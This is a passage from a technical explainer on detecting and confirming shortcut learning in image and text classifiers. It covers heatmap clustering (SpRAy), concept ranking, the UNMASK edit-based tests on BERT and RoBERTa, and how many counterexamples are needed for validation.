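One of them sorts heatmaps into groups. A heatmap shows the hospital tag only if the X-ray contains it, so the engineer might have to go through hundreds before she noticed a pattern. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which compares one explainer's heatmaps of one model across many pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. The user computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and links each one to the heatmaps most like it. The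 strength of a link can be

similarity = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two heatmaps as lists of numbers, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links reduce each heatmap to a few numbers, which the user can plot and group.

In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and all the remaining digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two groups, one where the model used the colour and one where it used the shape. A user could discover that the model used colour by looking at the two groups, without suspecting it beforehand.

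SpRAy did much worse on harder cues. Delzer and Bender trained a model to recognise smiling faces in pictures that all had a watermark, which was bold in 98% of the smiling pictures and 2% of the others. SpRAy put 30 of the non-smiling pictures in the bold group, but only six belonged there. When the cue was gender, the researchers couldn't get usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have reproduced their results, which is a serious weakness when the shortcut is unknown.

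Sometimes SpRAy grouped the pictures by a cue that Delzer and Bender weren't looking for. In tissue slides from two hospitals, they wanted it to find the difference in colour between the hospitals, but it picked out a black bar that covered part of some slides and, by chance, appeared only on healthy tissue. They treat the bar as a distraction, but an engineer looking for unknown cues would want to know about it. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the model relied on the bar, so it remains a candidate.

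Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, start from words instead. TCAV users have to choose the concepts they want to test. Here the list consists of the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms, so nobody has to suspect any particular one. The method has four steps:

1. A separate model, trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each word fits each picture in an unlabelled collection.
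2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the tested model's internal activity that best predicts those scores.
3. The gradient shows how much the probability of an answer, such as "malignant", changes along that direction. The method averages this over all the pictures.
4. The researchers repeat the process on resampled collections and keep the words whose effect differs reliably from zero. They divide the significance threshold by the number of words, so with 20,000 words a result needs p < 0.0000025.

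When Janizek and colleagues asked a model to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, "wiring" ranked among the top concepts. The X-rays that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. They call this an obvious shortcut, because such devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The ranking is good evidence that something related to wires affects the output, but it doesn't show what would happen if the wires were missing from an X-ray.

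The word for a concept can also be misleading. For photographs of skin lesions, the top concepts included "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin), but the pictures that activated them most showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The researchers therefore drew purple dots on generated pictures of skin. As the ranking had suggested, the dots raised the predicted probability of cancer on both light and dark skin when the prompt had no worked examples, but only on dark skin when it did.

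The method also did well in tests with planted cues. In 60 runs, the inspected pictures paired a label with a cue that had counted against that label in training. The ranking still got the direction of the cue's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated the pictures' content with the model's outputs. But the ranking method failed when the cue was an object's position, such as left or right, which heatmaps show well. It also requires access to the model's gradients, which many commercial suppliers don't provide.

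### Confirming that the model uses a cue

Sentences are easier to edit than X-rays, and *UNMASK* describes a procedure for both discovering and confirming spurious correlations in text. In its main task, a classifier is given pairs of sentences from a collection called MNLI and must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

In the discovery step, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the second sentence. The researchers run the code on 5,000 labelled examples and keep the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. They start with 625 candidates and select ten.

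At this point, the patterns are only correlations in the data. The screening step looks at how the trained classifier handles examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. A classifier that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when a pair contains negation. To check this, the researchers use a two-proportion test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

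Here p₁ is the share of examples with the cue for which the model predicts the cue's label, p₂ is the same share for examples without the cue, and p is the share for both groups combined. The two groups contain n₁ and n₂ examples. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 40 of 200 pairs with negation and 80 of 800 pairs without it. Then p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.10 and p is 0.12, which gives a z of 3.9. Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 20,000 tests.

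All ten cues passed the screen for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa, so this step removed none of them. Passing doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the cue, because pairs with negation may differ from the others in another way that misleads the classifier.

In the last step, a language model rewrites a pair to remove the cue without changing the correct label. Running the code again shows whether the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The researchers count a cue as confirmed if the edits lower the probability of the cue's label by more than a small threshold and the fall is statistically significant.

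In all three training runs, this confirmed the same nine of the ten cues for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa. Four of the cues are shown below. The odds ratio measures how strongly the cue is associated with its label in the data, where 1 means no association. The changes are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change after edit | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
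| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

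BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, but only BERT relied on the third cue, so correlations in the training data aren't enough to show what a classifier relies on. The researchers draw a similar lesson from the last cue, which has the strongest association of all but wasn't confirmed for either classifier. That example is less convincing, because the average drop of 7.4 points is almost as large as the drop for negation. The cue probably failed because the result wasn't statistically significant. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which leaves few examples to edit, so the test may have been too weak to confirm it.

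The discovery step is also less impressive than it looks. Researchers have known about the word-overlap and negation cues in this kind of data since 2018 or 2019, so the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text that describes them. The procedure also finds only cues that someone can write as a rule about the text, which excludes differences in topic or style.

For X-rays, the equivalent of a text edit is changing part of the image. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a study of COVID-19 classifiers in which radiologists looked for spurious cues in heatmaps. These included laterality markers, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then generated altered X-rays to see what would change the prediction.

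A simple way to check whether a marker matters is to swap it with the marker from another X-ray. The output may change just because the model reacts to the edges that any pasted patch leaves, so the engineer should also swap a random patch of the same size between the same two X-rays. If swapping the marker changes the output by 0.12 on average and swapping a random patch changes it by 0.10, most of the effect probably comes from the pasting. If the random patch changes it by only 0.01, the marker itself very likely matters.

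### Does a confirmed cue have to be spurious?

Editing can show that a model uses a cue, but not whether it should. *UNMASK* illustrates this with a second task, recognising toxic comments. The edits confirmed that the classifiers relied on religious keywords and on words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, and removing the insults lowered it by 67. (These are upper limits, because the edits often removed several cues at once.) Mentioning Christians doesn't make a comment toxic, but calling someone an idiot may be what the classifier should detect.

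Oh and Jin (2026) make the general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, which discusses models that scientists use to learn about nature. Such a model is *reliable* if its predictions match outcomes in the world, and an explanation of it is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does. Neither test covers how the world produces those outcomes, so even perfect scores on both can't show that the model's features play a real part in the process, since a feature may just be a useful artefact of the training data.

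When the goal is prediction, Oh and Jin accept the objection that good predictions are sometimes enough. If the hospital tag will always accompany arthritis, a model that relies on it will keep giving the right answers. But to know that the tag always will, the engineer has to know why it accompanies arthritis now, and she can't learn that from a heatmap of the tag.

Their argument concerns claims about causes and mechanisms, but whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. For example, the wires in the "wiring" concept are a shortcut if the task is to detect disease, but a pacemaker wire is part of the right answer if "abnormal" means any X-ray that shows something other than a healthy, untreated chest.

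Besides the definition of the task, the engineer needs to know how the cue got into the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that come from the way people collected the data from those that exist in the world. If the arthritis patients came from a hospital that tags its X-rays, the correlation between tag and arthritis should weaken or disappear in data from other hospitals. A correlation that exists in the world, such as the one between chest tubes and collapsed lungs, can hold in every hospital. To expose it, the engineer needs a clinician to suggest cases where it doesn't hold, such as patients with untreated collapsed lungs.

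A cue that looks strange may also be legitimate. If the model relies on a patch of bone that radiologists usually ignore, that patch may show a real sign of arthritis. Oh and Jin suggest outside evidence that could support such a claim, including independent theory, findings from similar systems that scientists already understand, and experiments on the phenomenon itself.

Edits that preserve the correct answer bring in some of this knowledge, because someone has to judge whether the answer is still correct. This helps explain the result of a control experiment on film reviews in *UNMASK*. Words such as "superb" were strongly associated with positive reviews, but removing them had almost no effect, and the test confirmed none of the 13 cues. The researchers had expected this, since such words express what the classifier should detect. An edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add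 other praise, which the classifier can use instead, so the result doesn't mean that the classifier ignores words of praise.

### How many counterexamples are enough?

New data can expose a shortcut only if it contains enough cases that break the correlation between the cue and the label. Delzer and Bender studied what happens when such cases are scarce, as they often are in medicine. For most of their tasks, they had 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation, the step used to choose between versions of a model. In the most skewed datasets, 98% of the pictures followed the spurious correlation. Each of the two groups that broke it, such as healthy tissue from the hospital that mostly supplied cancer slides, had only two validation pictures.

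Ordinary validation accuracy did not reveal the problem. The model for tissue slides correctly classified 99.0% of the validation pictures, but only 55.3% of the pictures in a test set where every combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common.

Weighting all groups equally is better, but a group with two pictures can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one version of a model gets 80% of the pictures in an exceptional group right and another gets 50% right. If their errors are independent, the better version will score higher on two pictures only 56% of the time. It will tie 33% of the time and score lower 11% of the time.

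The experiments showed signs of this. Some methods for correcting shortcuts did better with SpRAy's imperfect labels for the cue than with the true ones. The largest gain in test accuracy, averaged over the groups, was from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender think the two-picture groups are the most likely reason for such fluctuations, and conclude that choosing a model this way is unreliable.

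An engineer needs about 60 pictures in the group to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The screening step in *UNMASK* has the same requirement, since it relies on examples where the label contradicts the cue. If she can't collect enough real examples, she can paste the tag onto X-rays of healthy knees and use a random patch as the control, but only once she has identified the tag as a candidate cue.

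### One model and two conflicting explanations

An engineer in this position could work through the following checks:

1. **Rule out a harmless difference.** Run both explainers again, and make sure that they explain the same output and use comparable baselines and value functions. If the conflict disappears, it was no evidence of a shortcut.
2. **Collect candidates from both explanations.** Include regions that only one of them highlights, and don't discard the less plausible explanation. Then look for recurring patterns across many inputs, for example with heatmap clustering or concept ranking.
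3. **Edit one candidate at a time.** Add it to some inputs and remove it from others without changing the correct answer. Compare the effect with that of a random edit of the same size.
4. **Look for real counterexamples.** Find cases where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, and check whether the model makes more errors there. Report how many cases there were.
5. **Ask someone who knows the task.** They should explain how the cue gets into the data and whether the model may use it. If they can't tell, collect data in which the cue and the label vary independently.
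6. **Keep failed searches open.** If no candidate passes, record which cues the tests covered and how large an effect they could have missed. The model may still rely on a cue that nobody tested.
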